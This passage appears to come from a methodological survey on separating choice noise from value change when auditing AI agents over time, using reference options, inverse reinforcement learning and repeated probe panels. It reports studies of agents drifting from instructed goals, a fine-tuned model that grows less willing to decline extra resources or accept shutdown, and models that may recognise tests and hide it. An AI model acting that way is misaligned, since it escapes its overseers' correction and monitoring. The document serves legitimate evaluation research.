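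Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, found smaller effects in Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Jev classified short texts, so the study tested judgements about the right answer, not preferences. They measured how adding a third label changed the log odds between the correct label and its strongest rival. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically moved the log odds by 0.20 or more, excluding random variation between identical requests.

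The largest changes came from adding a paraphrase of the rival label, which is like adding the blue bus. Under the softmax rule, the correct label's probability should have fallen from 0.656 to about 0.49, but it fell only to 0.640. The paraphrase took nearly all its share from the label it resembled. A reference that closely resembles the target could take choices from the target and make it look less valuable than it is. Effects also grew with the number of options, reaching log odds changes of about 1 in lists of 255 labels, so adding many references to one menu is risky.

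### Menus or separate pairs

Using the same menu on every date removes only part of the problem. Suppose putting R1 in the menu adds 0.5 to the log odds of the target over R0. In the original example, this menu effect moves the target's place from 0.5 to 1.5/2 = 0.75. If the temperature doubles and the menu effect halves along with the rest of the log odds, the place stays at 0.75, and the experimenter correctly finds no change. But if the menu effect stays at 0.5, the place rises to 1, and the target seems to have gained value although only the noise has changed.

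The experimenter can avoid this by offering each pair separately, so that R1 is not in view during the choice between the target and R0. With a language model, each choice should also start in a fresh conversation, as in Buchanan and Foster's experiments. The wording should stay the same. When Buchanan and Foster presented the portfolios in a compact format, the estimated risk aversion of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002. Such a change could alter the relative value of every reference.

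Separate pairs also allow a test of the softmax model. If it holds, then

log odds of R1 over R0 = (log odds of R1 over target) + (log odds of target over R0)

In the original example, this is 2 = 1 + 1. The equation is a test only if it can fail, which is possible with separate pairs but not in a single menu, where it always holds by arithmetic.

This test is stricter than checking whether the agent's rankings are consistent. Suppose the log odds over R0 are 1 for the target and 2 for R1, but the log odds of R1 over the target are 3. The agent ranks the three options consistently, but the first two log odds place the target at 0.5, while the last two place it at 1 − 3/2 = −0.5. Buchanan and Foster's high consistency scores for pairs therefore do not establish that language models would pass this test.

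Using pairs can also give the wrong value for the target if the agent adapts to the range of values on offer. If the adaptation is complete, all three pairs have the same log odds, and the target appears to be worth as much as R1 wherever it really lies between the references. The addition test would detect this. If each pair has log odds of 2, the two pairs containing the target add up to 4, not the 2 found for the pair of references. A menu containing all three options would avoid the problem by keeping the range the same.

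Another possibility is to ask about each option separately. When Rajput and colleagues replaced the list of labels with a yes-or-no question for each one, adding labels had almost no effect on the scores, but the model picked the correct label 8.7 percentage points less often. Using this method for preferences is also difficult because an agent asked whether it would do a task must compare the task with not doing it, and the value of that unstated alternative may drift.

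Separate pairs are the better default for language models because an irrelevant option can strongly affect their choices. Repeating some comparisons as a menu is a useful check, since interference from a third option affects only the menu and adaptation to the range of each pair affects only the pairs. If both methods show the target moving in the same direction between two dates, neither problem is likely to explain the change on its own.

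## Changing the environment in tasks with many steps

An agent that plans ahead may choose an action both for its own sake and for what it leads to later. For example, it may work on its assigned task because it likes the task, or because the work earns it something it wants at the next step. The designs described so far do not account for the later effects of a choice, so they cannot separate these motives. An experimenter can separate them by changing what follows from each action, but this does not separate noise from reward.

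### The soft Bellman equation

Suppose an agent chooses at each step between its assigned task and a side task. If it works on the assigned task, its operator gives it extra computing time for the next step. This creates two situations, with and without extra computing time. The agent values working on the assigned task at 1 and having extra computing time at 2, and its choice temperature τ is 1. Its discount factor γ, the weight it gives to rewards one step later, is 0.5.

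The standard model extends the softmax rule to such tasks. Write r(x, a) for the reward of action a in situation x, and V(x) for the total value of being in situation x, including what may follow. Then

Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + γ × (average of V over the situations that may follow)

V(x) = τ × log[sum over all actions a of exp(Q(x, a)/τ)]

P(a in situation x) = exp((Q(x, a) − V(x)) / τ)

The last line is the softmax rule with the immediate reward replaced by Q, which includes future value. The first two lines together form the soft Bellman equation. V appears on both sides, but the equation has only one solution if γ is below 1.

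In the example, each action has the same consequences in both situations, so having extra computing time adds exactly 2 to V. The log odds of choosing the assigned task are (1 + 0.5 × 2)/1 = 2, so the agent chooses it 88% of the time in either situation.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Other rewards would lead to the same choices:

| What the agent values | Assigned task, with extra time | Side task, with extra time | Assigned task, without | Side task, without |
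|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task at 1, computing time at 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Task at 2, computing time at 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Task at 0, computing time at 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The log odds are 2 in every row, so we can't distinguish an agent that only likes the task from one that does it only to get computing time.

These rows differ by what researchers call potential shaping. Pick any number Φ(x) for each situation, called its potential, and replace the reward by

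r(x, a) + Φ(x) − γ × (average of Φ over the situations that may follow)

Setting Φ to 2 when the agent has extra computing time and to 0 when it doesn't turns the first row into the third. The agent then gains 2 whenever it has extra time and loses 1 whenever it takes the action that leads to extra time. A gain of 2 one step later is worth 1 now, so the gain and the loss cancel.

Kang gives the general proof. If V(x) rises by Φ(x) in every situation, the future part of Q rises by γ times the average of Φ, which cancels the last term of the new reward. Q(x, a) therefore rises by Φ(x) for every action in situation x, and adding the same constant to all the options doesn't change the softmax choice probabilities.

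If the temperature, the discount factor and the consequences of each action are known, the only remaining ambiguity in the reward is the choice of value function V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that for any V, exactly one reward function produces the observed behaviour. V has one value for each situation, so n situations leave n unknown numbers.

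More data from the same environment do not help distinguish between rewards that produce the same behaviour there. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that the squared error in an estimated reward can shrink in inverse proportion to the number of recorded sequences, but its measure of error ignores differences between such rewards.

Analysts often rely on an assumption to choose among the possible rewards. Economists may assume they know the reward of one action in every situation, such as the cost of replacing a bus engine. If an analyst assumes the side task is always worth 0, the behaviour in the example implies the rewards in the second row. If the analyst assumes rewards depend only on the situation, as some machine-learning methods do, the same behaviour implies those in the third. Both assumptions fit the data perfectly, but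 both are wrong if the first row gives the true rewards.

### How a second environment helps

Suppose the operator now hands out the extra computing time by coin flip, whatever the agent does. The agent's choice no longer affects its future, so only its liking for the task matters. The agent in the first row would choose the assigned task 73% of the time, the one in the second row 88%, and the one in the third row 50%.

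Behaviour in a single environment reveals only the sum of immediate and future value. An analyst can work out how much each contributes by also observing behaviour in a second environment, where future value changes in a known way and immediate rewards stay the same.

Cao and colleagues proved that behaviour in two environments identifies the reward up to an added constant if the environments differ enough that no other change to the reward leaves behaviour the same in both. The environments can differ in what follows from each action or in the discount factor. In their numerical test with 10 situations and 5 actions, rewards fitted to behaviour under a discount factor of 0.95 reproduced that behaviour almost perfectly but were wrong. Adding behaviour under a discount factor of 0.25 recovered the true rewards up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

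Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this requirement into a condition that is easier to check. Since the reward is the same in both environments, each action in each situation gives the equation

τ log P₁ + V₁(x) − γ₁ × (average next V₁) = τ log P₂ + V₂(x) − γ₂ × (average next V₂)

where the subscripts refer to the two environments. With n situations, the unknowns are the n values of V₁ and the n values of V₂. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the equations contain 2n − 1 independent constraints on these unknowns, a number known as the rank of the system. In the example, n is 2 and the coin-flip environment gives the required rank of 3.

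Changing only the discount factor is not always enough. If the agent's actions never affect what happens next, as in the coin-flip environment, its choices are the same under every discount factor.

Rolland and colleagues prove that the full reward can't be identified, whatever environments are used, if part of the situation changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. For example, if a firm values high productivity in its industry but can't influence it, the extra value is the same whatever the firm does. In an investment model of this kind with 400 situations, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799. Assuming the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities, including sales and investment, solved the problem.

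A deadline can also provide the necessary variation. On the last step, extra computing time for the next step is worthless, so the three agents in the table would again choose the assigned task 73%, 88% and 50% of the time. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which behaviour up to a deadline identifies the reward up to a constant. In particular, the reward must not change over time, and the analyst must know how much the agent values the final situation. This may be the easiest method to use with an AI agent, because an operator can announce that a session is about to end but cannot readily set how much the agent discounts the future. It fails if the agent does not believe the announcement or cares about what happens after the session.

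Comparing environments that differ only slightly gives imprecise estimates. If the analyst compares behaviour in the example under discount factors of 0.5 and 0.25, an error of 0.1 in the log odds changes the estimated value of computing time by 0.4. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.45, the same error changes the estimate by 2, which is enough to confuse the first row of the table with the second or third.

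The idea of choosing environments to learn an agent's reward is older than these theorems. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) considered an experimenter who watches an agent in a series of environments. They showed that an experimenter who can freely choose what follows from each action needs only a few environments to learn the reward. If only certain environments are available, picking the most informative one at each stage works nearly as well as the best possible selection. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops a similar approach in which the learner uses the behaviour seen so far to select the next environment.

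### Why no environment fixes the scale

Amin and Singh found that two ambiguities remain in every environment, an added constant and the overall scale of the reward. Cao and colleagues found that only the constant remains. The results differ because Amin and Singh study agents that never make mistakes, whose behaviour stays the same when every reward doubles. A noisy agent chooses more consistently when its rewards double, so the scale can be inferred from its behaviour, but only relative to its temperature. Cao and colleagues assume that the temperature is known, and set it to 1 in their numerical test.

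Without that assumption, the scale is not identified. To see this, divide the soft Bellman equation by τ, and write R for r/τ and U for V/τ:

U(x) = log[sum over all actions a of exp(R(x, a) + γ × average next U)]

P(a in situation x) = exp(R(x, a) + γ × average next U − U(x))

The temperature no longer appears, and this holds in every environment because the division does not change the discount factor or the probabilities of what happens next. Tasks with many steps therefore have the same scale ambiguity as one-step choices, and once two environments differ enough, adding more does not identify R any better.

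Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, prove the same result and show that behaviour in one environment with n situations leaves n + 1 numbers undetermined, namely one potential for each situation and the temperature. Their method sorts recorded paths into groups that differ in reward or temperature, and fixes the scale by requiring every reward function to have the same overall size.

Zhu and colleagues applied the method to 140 migration records from 79 white storks, and four types of reward and three temperatures scored best on a statistical criterion. Since the method scales every reward function to the same size, a high temperature may mean that a stork is less consistent or that it cares less about where it goes.

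Other common assumptions do not fix the scale either. Setting one action's reward to 0 in every situation fixes only the zero point, as with the outside option. If the reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, doubling the reward doubles the weights. To fix the scale, the analyst would need to know one of the weights or some other nonzero reward difference.

### Adding a pair of known value

Once behaviour in several environments has identified R up to a constant, one known reward difference is enough to find τ. A pair of reference options can provide that difference. Multiplying every difference in R by τ then gives the true reward differences.

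The table shows how the two designs work together in the example. The reference options differ in value by 2, and the last column shows how often the agent chooses the better one. In all four changed states, the agent chooses the assigned task 73% of the time in the original environment.

| State of the agent | Assigned task, original environment | Assigned task, computing time by coin flip | Better reference option |
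|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.1% | 73.1% | 88.1% |
| Temperature doubled | 73.1% | 62.2% | 73.1% |
| Values task and computing time half as much | 73.1% | 62.2% | 88.1% |
| No longer likes the task | 73.1% | 50.0% | 88.1% |
| No longer wants computing time | 73.1% | 73.1% | 88.1% |

Changing the environment shows whether the agent has lost interest in the task or in the computing time, but it doesn't distinguish a higher temperature from a loss of interest in both. The reference pair identifies a higher temperature but doesn't distinguish between the last three rows. An audit of an agent that plans ahead therefore needs both tests. The reference pair works only if the difference in value between its two options has not changed.

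Both reference options must also lead to the same future. If the better one gave the agent extra computing time, the original agent's log odds for that pair would be 3 instead of 2, and an analyst who ignored the future value would underestimate the temperature.

The number of choices that follow an option also affects its value. Suppose one option leads to a single task worth 3 and another leads to a choice between two tasks worth 3 each. In the soft Bellman equation, the second option has a value of 3 + τ log 2, which is 3.69 at a temperature τ of 1 and 4.39 at a temperature of 2. A rise in temperature can therefore move an agent's switching point even if its rewards stay the same. Giving every option the same follow-up choices avoids this problem.

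The extra value comes from the model's assumption that the agent benefits from variety or from more chances to suit its tastes of the moment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) examines another softmax model, in which the agent values each action as if it would choose perfectly from then on, so a second, equally good task adds no value. Potential shaping still leaves behaviour unchanged, and the paper's result on what behaviour determines about the reward again takes the temperature as given.

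Finally, the temperature must be the same in every environment, or the analyst must measure it in each. Suppose the original agent finds the coin-flip rule confusing and its temperature rises to 2 in the new environment. Its log odds are 2 in the original environment and 0.5 in the new one. An analyst who assumes a temperature of 1 in both would conclude that the agent values the task at 0.5 and computing time at 3, when the true values are 1 and 2. Offering the reference pair in both environments would reveal the mistake, because its log odds would fall from 2 to 1.

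## Repeating the same choices over time

A pair of reference options can show whether an agent's temperature differs between two dates, just as it can between two environments. When researchers ask the same people the same questions at different dates, they call it a panel design. For an AI agent, the experimenter writes a fixed set of choice problems, called probes, and gives the agent the whole set at each date. Some probes offer only reference options, and others include the tasks under study. The experimenter repeats each probe many times, always in a fresh conversation. The experimenter can often separate noise from a change in reward by looking at the pattern of changes across the set, but not from any single probe.

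### One factor for every probe

Under the softmax rule, the log odds on a probe are the difference between the two options' rewards, divided by τ. If the rewards stay the same and τ doubles, the log odds on every probe halve. If one option gains value instead, only the log odds on probes that include it change.

Suppose the assigned task is worth 4 to the agent, the side task is worth 2, and three reference options, R0, R1 and R2, are worth 2, 3 and 3.5. With τ = 1, the log odds for four probes start at 2, 1, −1 and 0.5. The table gives the log odds in each state, with the share of choices in brackets.

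| State of the agent | Assigned over side task | R1 over R0 | Side task over R1 | R2 over R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 (88.1%) | 1 (73.1%) | −1 (26.9%) | 0.5 (62.2%) |
| Temperature doubled | 1 (73.1%) | 0.5 (62.2%) | −0.5 (37.8%) | 0.25 (56.2%) |
| Side task gained 1 | 1 (73.1%) | 1 (73.1%) | 0 (50.0%) | 0.5 (62.2%) |
| Both changes | 0.5 (62.2%) | 0.5 (62.2%) | 0 (50.0%) | 0.25 (56.2%) |

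The first probe alone cannot distinguish a doubled temperature from a more appealing side task. The reference probes can, because their results change only if the temperature does.

A change in temperature also cannot move the choice probability on a probe across 50%, because multiplying log odds by a positive number never changes their sign. If an agent used to prefer R1 to the side task and now prefers the side task, its values have changed, whether or not its noise has changed too.

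Averaging the probes into one score loses this information. When the side task gains value, the average of the four shares rises only from 62.6% to 64.6%, although one probe's share falls by 15 percentage points and another's rises by 23.

The panel still depends on stable reference options, since a halving of everything the agent values would also halve all four log odds.

### Estimating the factor and the drift

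The analyst can write the change on each probe as

later log odds = c × earlier log odds + d

where c is the same for all probes at a given date, and d is specific to the probe. If the reference gaps are stable, c is the old temperature divided by the new one. With n probes, the later date supplies n log odds, but there are n + 1 unknowns, so the analyst needs a further assumption.

The simplest assumption is that d = 0 for the reference probes. When both changes have happened, these probes give c = 0.5. The other two probes then have d = −0.5 and d = 0.5, and dividing by c converts these to reward changes of −1 and 1 on the original scale. We would expect equal and opposite changes on the two probes that share the side task if only the side task's reward had risen by 1.

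An analyst who doesn't trust any particular reference can instead assume that most probes have not drifted, and choose the c that minimizes the sum of the absolute unexplained changes. This can fail when the panel is small. In the example, half the probes contain the side task, and the method gives c = 0.25, with a total of 0.625, compared with 1 for the correct value of 0.5. With two more stable probes, whose initial log odds are 1 and 1.5, the method gives 0.5.

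Probes near indifference are of little use for estimating c, because c multiplies a value difference that is close to zero. They are good for detecting drift, however, since a small change in value moves the share most when the agent is undecided. A panel therefore needs some probes where the agent has a clear preference and some where it is nearly indifferent.

### A regression that imitates rising noise

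If we estimate c by plotting the later log odds against the earlier ones and fitting a line through the origin, the slope will be too flat because the earlier log odds are themselves estimates. By chance, some probes look more extreme at the first date than they really are, then fall back toward their true values at the second. This flattens the slope just as a general shrinking of preferences would, so it can be mistaken for a rise in temperature.

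If M is the average squared true log odds and E is the average sampling variance of the earlier estimates, then in a large panel

slope ≈ c × M / (M + E)

The sampling variance for a probe with n choices and a true share p is about 1/(np(1 − p)). In a panel with the same mix of log odds as the four probes above, M is 1.56. With 40 choices per probe, E is about 0.15, so an unchanged agent gives a slope of 0.91, and its temperature seems to have risen by 10%. If every probe has log odds of 0.5 or −0.5, the slope is 0.70 and the apparent rise is 43%. Adding more probes of the same kind makes the estimated slope more precise but does not remove this bias.

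Regressing the earlier log odds on the later ones shows the problem, because the slope is again 0.91, which implies that the temperature fell.

The remedy is to treat the true log odds at the first date as unknown and fit both dates together. Call them θ for a given probe. The model gives the probability of choosing the first option as

first date: 1 / (1 + exp(−θ))

second date: 1 / (1 + exp(−(cθ + d)))

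The joint likelihood is the probability of all the observed choices on both dates under these two formulas. The analyst finds the values of c, θ and d that maximize it, with d fixed at zero for the reference probes. An unusually high score at the first date then counts as partly luck, since θ also has to fit the second date. If each probe has few choices, assuming that the values of θ come from a common distribution helps. This assumption also prevents infinite log odds for a probe with a perfect score.

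Choosing probes because their results changed a lot in a pilot study creates a similar illusion. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, chose two of seven kinds of behaviour on this basis and wrote new questions for them. For one of the two, the pilot had shown a fall of about 18 percentage points, but the new questions showed a fall of 12.

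### A panel with drift of known strength

Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The probes covered other matters, such as whether the model would take more resources than its task needed. Every version of the model answered every probe twice, so the two sets of answers should have differed only by chance. On the resources questions, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, as expected from chance alone. The same check would catch a faulty estimate of c, because c should be 1 between two samples taken on the same day.

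Kaplan did not test for a common factor, but a rough test is possible with the published rates, which come from the model with step-by-step reasoning switched on.

| Behaviour | After correct advice only | After harmful advice only | Later log odds divided by earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines extra resources or power | 96.6% | 84.5% | 0.51 |
| Accepts being stopped or modified | 88.5% | 85.8% | 0.88 |
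| Refuses harmful requests | 78.6% | 62.3% | 0.39 |

If harmful training had only added noise, the three ratios should be about equal. A factor of 0.51 would have cut acceptance of oversight to 74%, well below the 86% observed, so noise alone is a poor explanation. The test is rough because each rate pools 30 or more questions with different log odds, and the harmful-requests set was too small to measure its ratio well.

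The answers also depended heavily on whether the model reasoned before replying. With training data that was three-quarters harmful, the rate of declining extra resources fell by 30 points when reasoning was off, but by only 1 point when it was on. Reasoning pushed every version toward the top of the scale, where changes are hard to see, though Kaplan argues that this explains only part of the gap. An experimenter should keep the reasoning setting the same across dates, and preferably run the panel both with and without reasoning each time.

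### Models in which rewards or noise change gradually

Some researchers fit a single model in which the reward or the temperature changes over time, instead of comparing separate dates. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) models the reward of each place in a maze as a weighted sum of "goal maps", with weights that change over time. One map might give a high reward at the water port and another at the exit. Each weight equals its previous value plus a small random step.

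Ashwood and colleagues use a model with no temperature parameter. They explain that larger weights make choices more consistent, as a lower temperature would. If an animal's choices became twice as noisy but its preferences stayed the same, all the fitted weights would halve.

Weights that move in opposite directions are more informative, because extra noise would shrink both. Ashwood and colleagues fitted the model to 200 runs by thirsty mice through a 127-node labyrinth. The weight on water started high and fell during a run, while the weight on home rose. After about six seconds, home became the more rewarding place. The model also predicted unseen runs far better than models with a fixed reward, but none of those models allowed the noise to vary.

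Jepma, Schaaf and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents*, instead let the noise change. They had 35 adults and 25 adolescents choose repeatedly between two options with uncertain payoffs. As the trials went on, both groups became less likely to choose the option that had paid less up to that point, even after allowing for the difference in average payoffs. Jepma and colleagues interpret this as declining exploration, which assumes that points mattered as much at the end of a block as at the start. They warn that inverse temperature absorbs any variation in choices that the rest of the model does not explain, so a reward change that the model leaves out may show up as noise.

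One could let both quantities vary, but then the analyst's assumptions about smoothness decide which of them absorbs a change. Suppose the logarithms of w and τ each take a random step between dates, with standard deviations σ_w and σ_τ. Choices reveal only the difference between the two logarithms. When choice sensitivity w/τ changes, the most probable explanation assigns to the temperature the fraction

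σ_τ² / (σ_w² + σ_τ²)

of the change on the logarithmic scale, and the rest to the payoff weight. Say sensitivity halves. With σ_w = 0.1 and σ_τ = 0.3, the model reports that τ rose by 87% and w fell by 7%. With the two standard deviations exchanged, it reports that w fell by 46% and τ rose by 7%. Both versions fit the choices equally well. A longer record doesn't help, because the fluctuations in sensitivity reveal only the sum σ_w² + σ_τ².

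The results also depend on how the model assumes rewards change. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) replaces gradual change with sudden switches between reward functions, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that switches are few, since otherwise the reward could be ambiguous at every time step. If an analyst requires rewards to change slowly but lets the temperature jump, a sudden change of goal will tend to look like a burst of noise. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) also allows an animal's choices to depend on its recent history. If the model omits this dependence, its effects will show up as changes in the reward or the noise.

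### Mice that met the same choices in a different order

*Sequential delay and probability discounting tasks in mice reveal anchoring effects* (Rojas, Curry-Pochy and colleagues, 2022) reports something close to a panel study of 15 mice over several months. The mice chose between a small drink immediately and a drink four times as large after a delay of 0 to 28 seconds. The delay grew longer during each session in some weeks and shorter in others. Each mouse went through both orders three times, then did the same with a large drink that came immediately but with a probability between 12.5% and 100%.

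At first, the order of conditions within a session strongly affected the mice's choices. They chose the delayed drink more often when sessions began with no delay. With training, this order effect disappeared for delays but partly remained for probabilities.

Rojas and colleagues fitted a softmax rule with inverse temperature β, in which a drink of size A delayed by D seconds is worth A × exp(−kD), where k is the discount rate. Using several delays lets the analyst separate k from β, because a mouse is indifferent when the delay is (ln 4)/k seconds, whatever its β. For k = 0.1, that is about 14 seconds.

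When the mice first experienced the shortening delays, they discounted more steeply and their choices were noisier than under the lengthening delays. Their choices became more consistent over later rounds. Rojas and colleagues conclude that both value and noise contributed to the changes in the delay task, and that noise was the main contributor in the probability task. The evidence for the conclusion about the probability task is mixed, because the estimated discount rate for uncertain drinks also differed significantly between schedules.

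β is again w/τ, so the drink may just have come to matter more to the mice. The model also has no term for repeating earlier choices, so a mouse that kept pressing the side it started on would distort both k and β. For a panel, this suggests presenting the probes in the same order at each date or shuffling them every time.

### Locating a change in a deployed AI agent

A deployed AI agent can change for reasons that do not apply to mice. The provider may replace or retrain the model. The operator may edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any conversation. Or the agent may change its behaviour during one long run as its context, the text it has received and produced so far, fills up. Asking the same probes in three settings separates these causes:

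| Where the experimenter asks the probes | What can change the answers between dates |
|---|---|
| Fresh conversation, original system prompt | The model, or the software and hardware that run it |
| Fresh conversation, current system prompt | All of the above, and edits to the prompt |
| Copy of the agent's current session | All of the above, and the accumulated context |

Comparing a copy of the agent's session with a fresh conversation that has the same prompt, on the same day, isolates the effect of context. If the agent favours the side task only in the copy, the context is responsible. The common-factor test can then show whether the context made the agent's choices noisier or changed what it favours.

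### Goal drift during long runs

Most experiments on drift in AI agents concern a single long run. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four language models each manage a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. News stories and emails then pushed it toward the other goal. The drift score was the share of the budget that went to goal-matching stocks in an undisturbed run, minus the same share in the test run. Each model had 20 pairs of runs.

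Arike and colleagues counted negative differences as zero, so noise alone produces a positive average. If the difference varied around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average score would be 0.04 without any drift. Some of their scores are far too large for this to matter, such as those between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit and the prompt was plainly worded. A score of 0.93 means at most 7% of the budget went to the profitable stocks, whereas an agent picking at random would have bought many more of them. Telling the agent that profit was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every model.

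In another test, the agent had to pursue one goal temporarily and then return to its main one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after an interim phase of 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made new investments that counted as drift in 240 runs. To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the interim phase with one token repeated to the same length, which produced little drift. Keeping the phase but replacing the agent's replies with meaningless strings produced more drift. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier replies, although most of the supporting correlations were not significant. Such copying is more like the repetition term in the model of Abels and colleagues than a higher temperature or a new aim.

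Newer models resist this kind of pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift in the original trading test for any of the newer models they tried, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But many of these models drifted after taking over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 held to its goal consistently.

Menon and colleagues' score runs from 0 to 1, and an agent that split its holdings evenly would get 0.5, so an average in the middle of the range could reflect either confusion or compromise. The results are clearer in an experiment where they rewrote the system prompt after 15 steps to reverse the goal. The agents almost always followed one goal or the other completely. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently pursued the old goal, even though it was no longer in the prompt,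 so their choices were steady rather than erratic.

Some apparent drift came from a misunderstanding of the budget. GPT-5-mini fell short of its goal until the prompt stated explicitly that the budget included stocks the model already held.

Testing drift in both directions is another way to rule out noise. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that three models readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, which are widely trained values, but resisted pressure to abandon those values. Noise alone would have caused drift in both directions. Violations also tended to become more frequent as a run went on.

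Long runs can deteriorate abruptly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes an experiment in which models managed a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These collapses were not clearly linked to how full the context was. Averaging the successful and collapsed runs would suggest a moderate rise in temperature that no single run showed.

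### Asking questions without disturbing the run

A probe inserted into a live session becomes part of the context and may influence what the agent does next. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *ContextEcho* by copying the session at a given point, asking the probe in the copy and then discarding the copy. They applied the method to records of 57 real coding sessions. As a control, they asked the same probes after meaningless filler text of the same length.

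A model might say in a fresh chat that it has no favourite programming language, but name Python after a long coding session. Ding and colleagues tested 23 models using one representative session and scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual assistant manner. In 17 models, the score differed from the filler control by at least 0.3 points. Answers to factual control questions hardly changed for nearly all the models, as stable reference probes should. The shift appeared early in the sessions and did not keep growing. Newer models varied widely in a later extension, with a shift of 1.2 points for Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6.

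*The Horizon Gap* treats compaction, in which software condenses an agent's earlier context to save space, as a possible cause of goal drift. Ding and colleagues found no such effect on their measure, which changed by an average of only 0.03 points across 169 compactions.

Their scores depend on which AI model does the judging. When five judges scored the larger set of sessions, their scores differed even in the direction of the average shift. The main comparison also used only one reply per probe at each point, so it cannot show whether a model's replies had become more variable. Asking each probe repeatedly in separate copies, with a fixed choice between two options, would give the log odds that the common-factor test needs.

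### Silent changes behind an interface

A provider may change a model without changing its name, so customers who use it through the provider's interface may not know that it has changed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a dated version of GPT-4o as an evaluator and measured its influence on another agent's preferences. That influence averaged 1.18 across eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs of the same procedure in June. The model's name had not changed, and the paper attributes the difference to an unannounced update, but a software fault could also have produced eight exact zeros.

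Researchers can monitor for such changes continuously with cheap tests. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and record the log probabilities of the possible first tokens of its reply. These vary slightly between requests, so the test compares their averages over several requests. In experiments, the test could detect a single step of fine-tuning. The researchers then monitored 189 services hourly for more than four months and found, for example, nine likely changes among 14 services run by the provider Fireworks.

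Many providers do not reveal log probabilities. To detect model changes in those cases, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*) use prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place. The log odds between two tokens are the difference between their logits divided by the decoding temperature T. At T = 0.1, a change of 0.1 in this difference raises one token's share of a tied pair from 50% to 73%. If one token already leads by 2, the same change has no visible effect because the model chooses that token essentially every time. Chauvin and colleagues found such near-ties on most of the 131 services they tested, and detected changes at about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier methods that see only the output.

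Both tests detect a change but don't identify its cause, which may be new weights, an edited system prompt or different hardware. In 2025, the version of Grok on the social network X had three incidents involving altered system prompts. That year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic also degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Such a fault can look like lapses. If 16% of requests had produced random choices between two options, accuracy on easy probes would have levelled off at 92%.

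An operator can therefore run a lightweight detector all the time and give the full panel whenever it detects a change. If the detector finds no change but the agent behaves differently in a long session, the context is the more likely cause.

### Remembered probes and recognised tests

A panel relies on the assumption that asking a question does not change later answers to it. People may remember what they chose and repeat it to be consistent, or improve with practice as the mice did. Starting a new conversation each time prevents this in a language model, unless the agent keeps a memory between conversations. Earlier questions may also affect later answers if the provider trains the next version on stored conversations that include them.

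The experimenter can guard against this by keeping some probes in reserve and using them to replace part of the set at each date. New wording may alter the choices, as it did in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiments, so the experimenter should run the old and new probes together on at least one date. Kaplan wrote six versions of each question and treated them as one question in the statistics, because answers to different versions tend to agree.

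It is harder to prevent a model from recognising the test. A model that recognises a probe may give the answer it predicts the tester wants. If it does this equally at every date, the panel may not detect drift that affects its real work. If a newer version recognises more probes than an older one, that difference alone will make the model's values appear to have changed.

Two AI judges rated Kaplan's probes about 6 out of 7 for resemblance to a test. But across the 30 questions about resources, answers to those that looked most like tests drifted no less than answers to the others. Most versions of the model mentioned being tested in their reasoning on 11% to 15% of probes. This rose to 75% when Kaplan first put 100 harmful medical answers in the conversation, a condition that caused no measurable drift. These results are mildly reassuring for one small model, but a more capable model could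 hide that it recognises a test. Probes built from decisions the agent already makes in its ordinary work would be harder to recognise, but they are usable only if the experimenter can present the same decision again at each date.

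## How many choices are needed, and which ones

An experimenter can use the right design and still learn little if the sample is too small or the choices are too easy. A design that would identify a quantity with unlimited data may not estimate it well from a few hundred choices.

In an example from Olschewski and colleagues, a risk-averse person has an exponent of 0.8 and a sensitivity of 0.12, and a risk-seeking person has an exponent of 1.2 and a sensitivity of 0.0188. Given the same two pairs of gambles, both people choose the second gamble about 74% of the time in one pair and 63% in the other. Unlimited data would tell them apart, because the shares are not exactly equal. But in the first pair the shares are 73.8% and 74.4%, and detecting that difference reliably would take more than 60,000 choices from each person.

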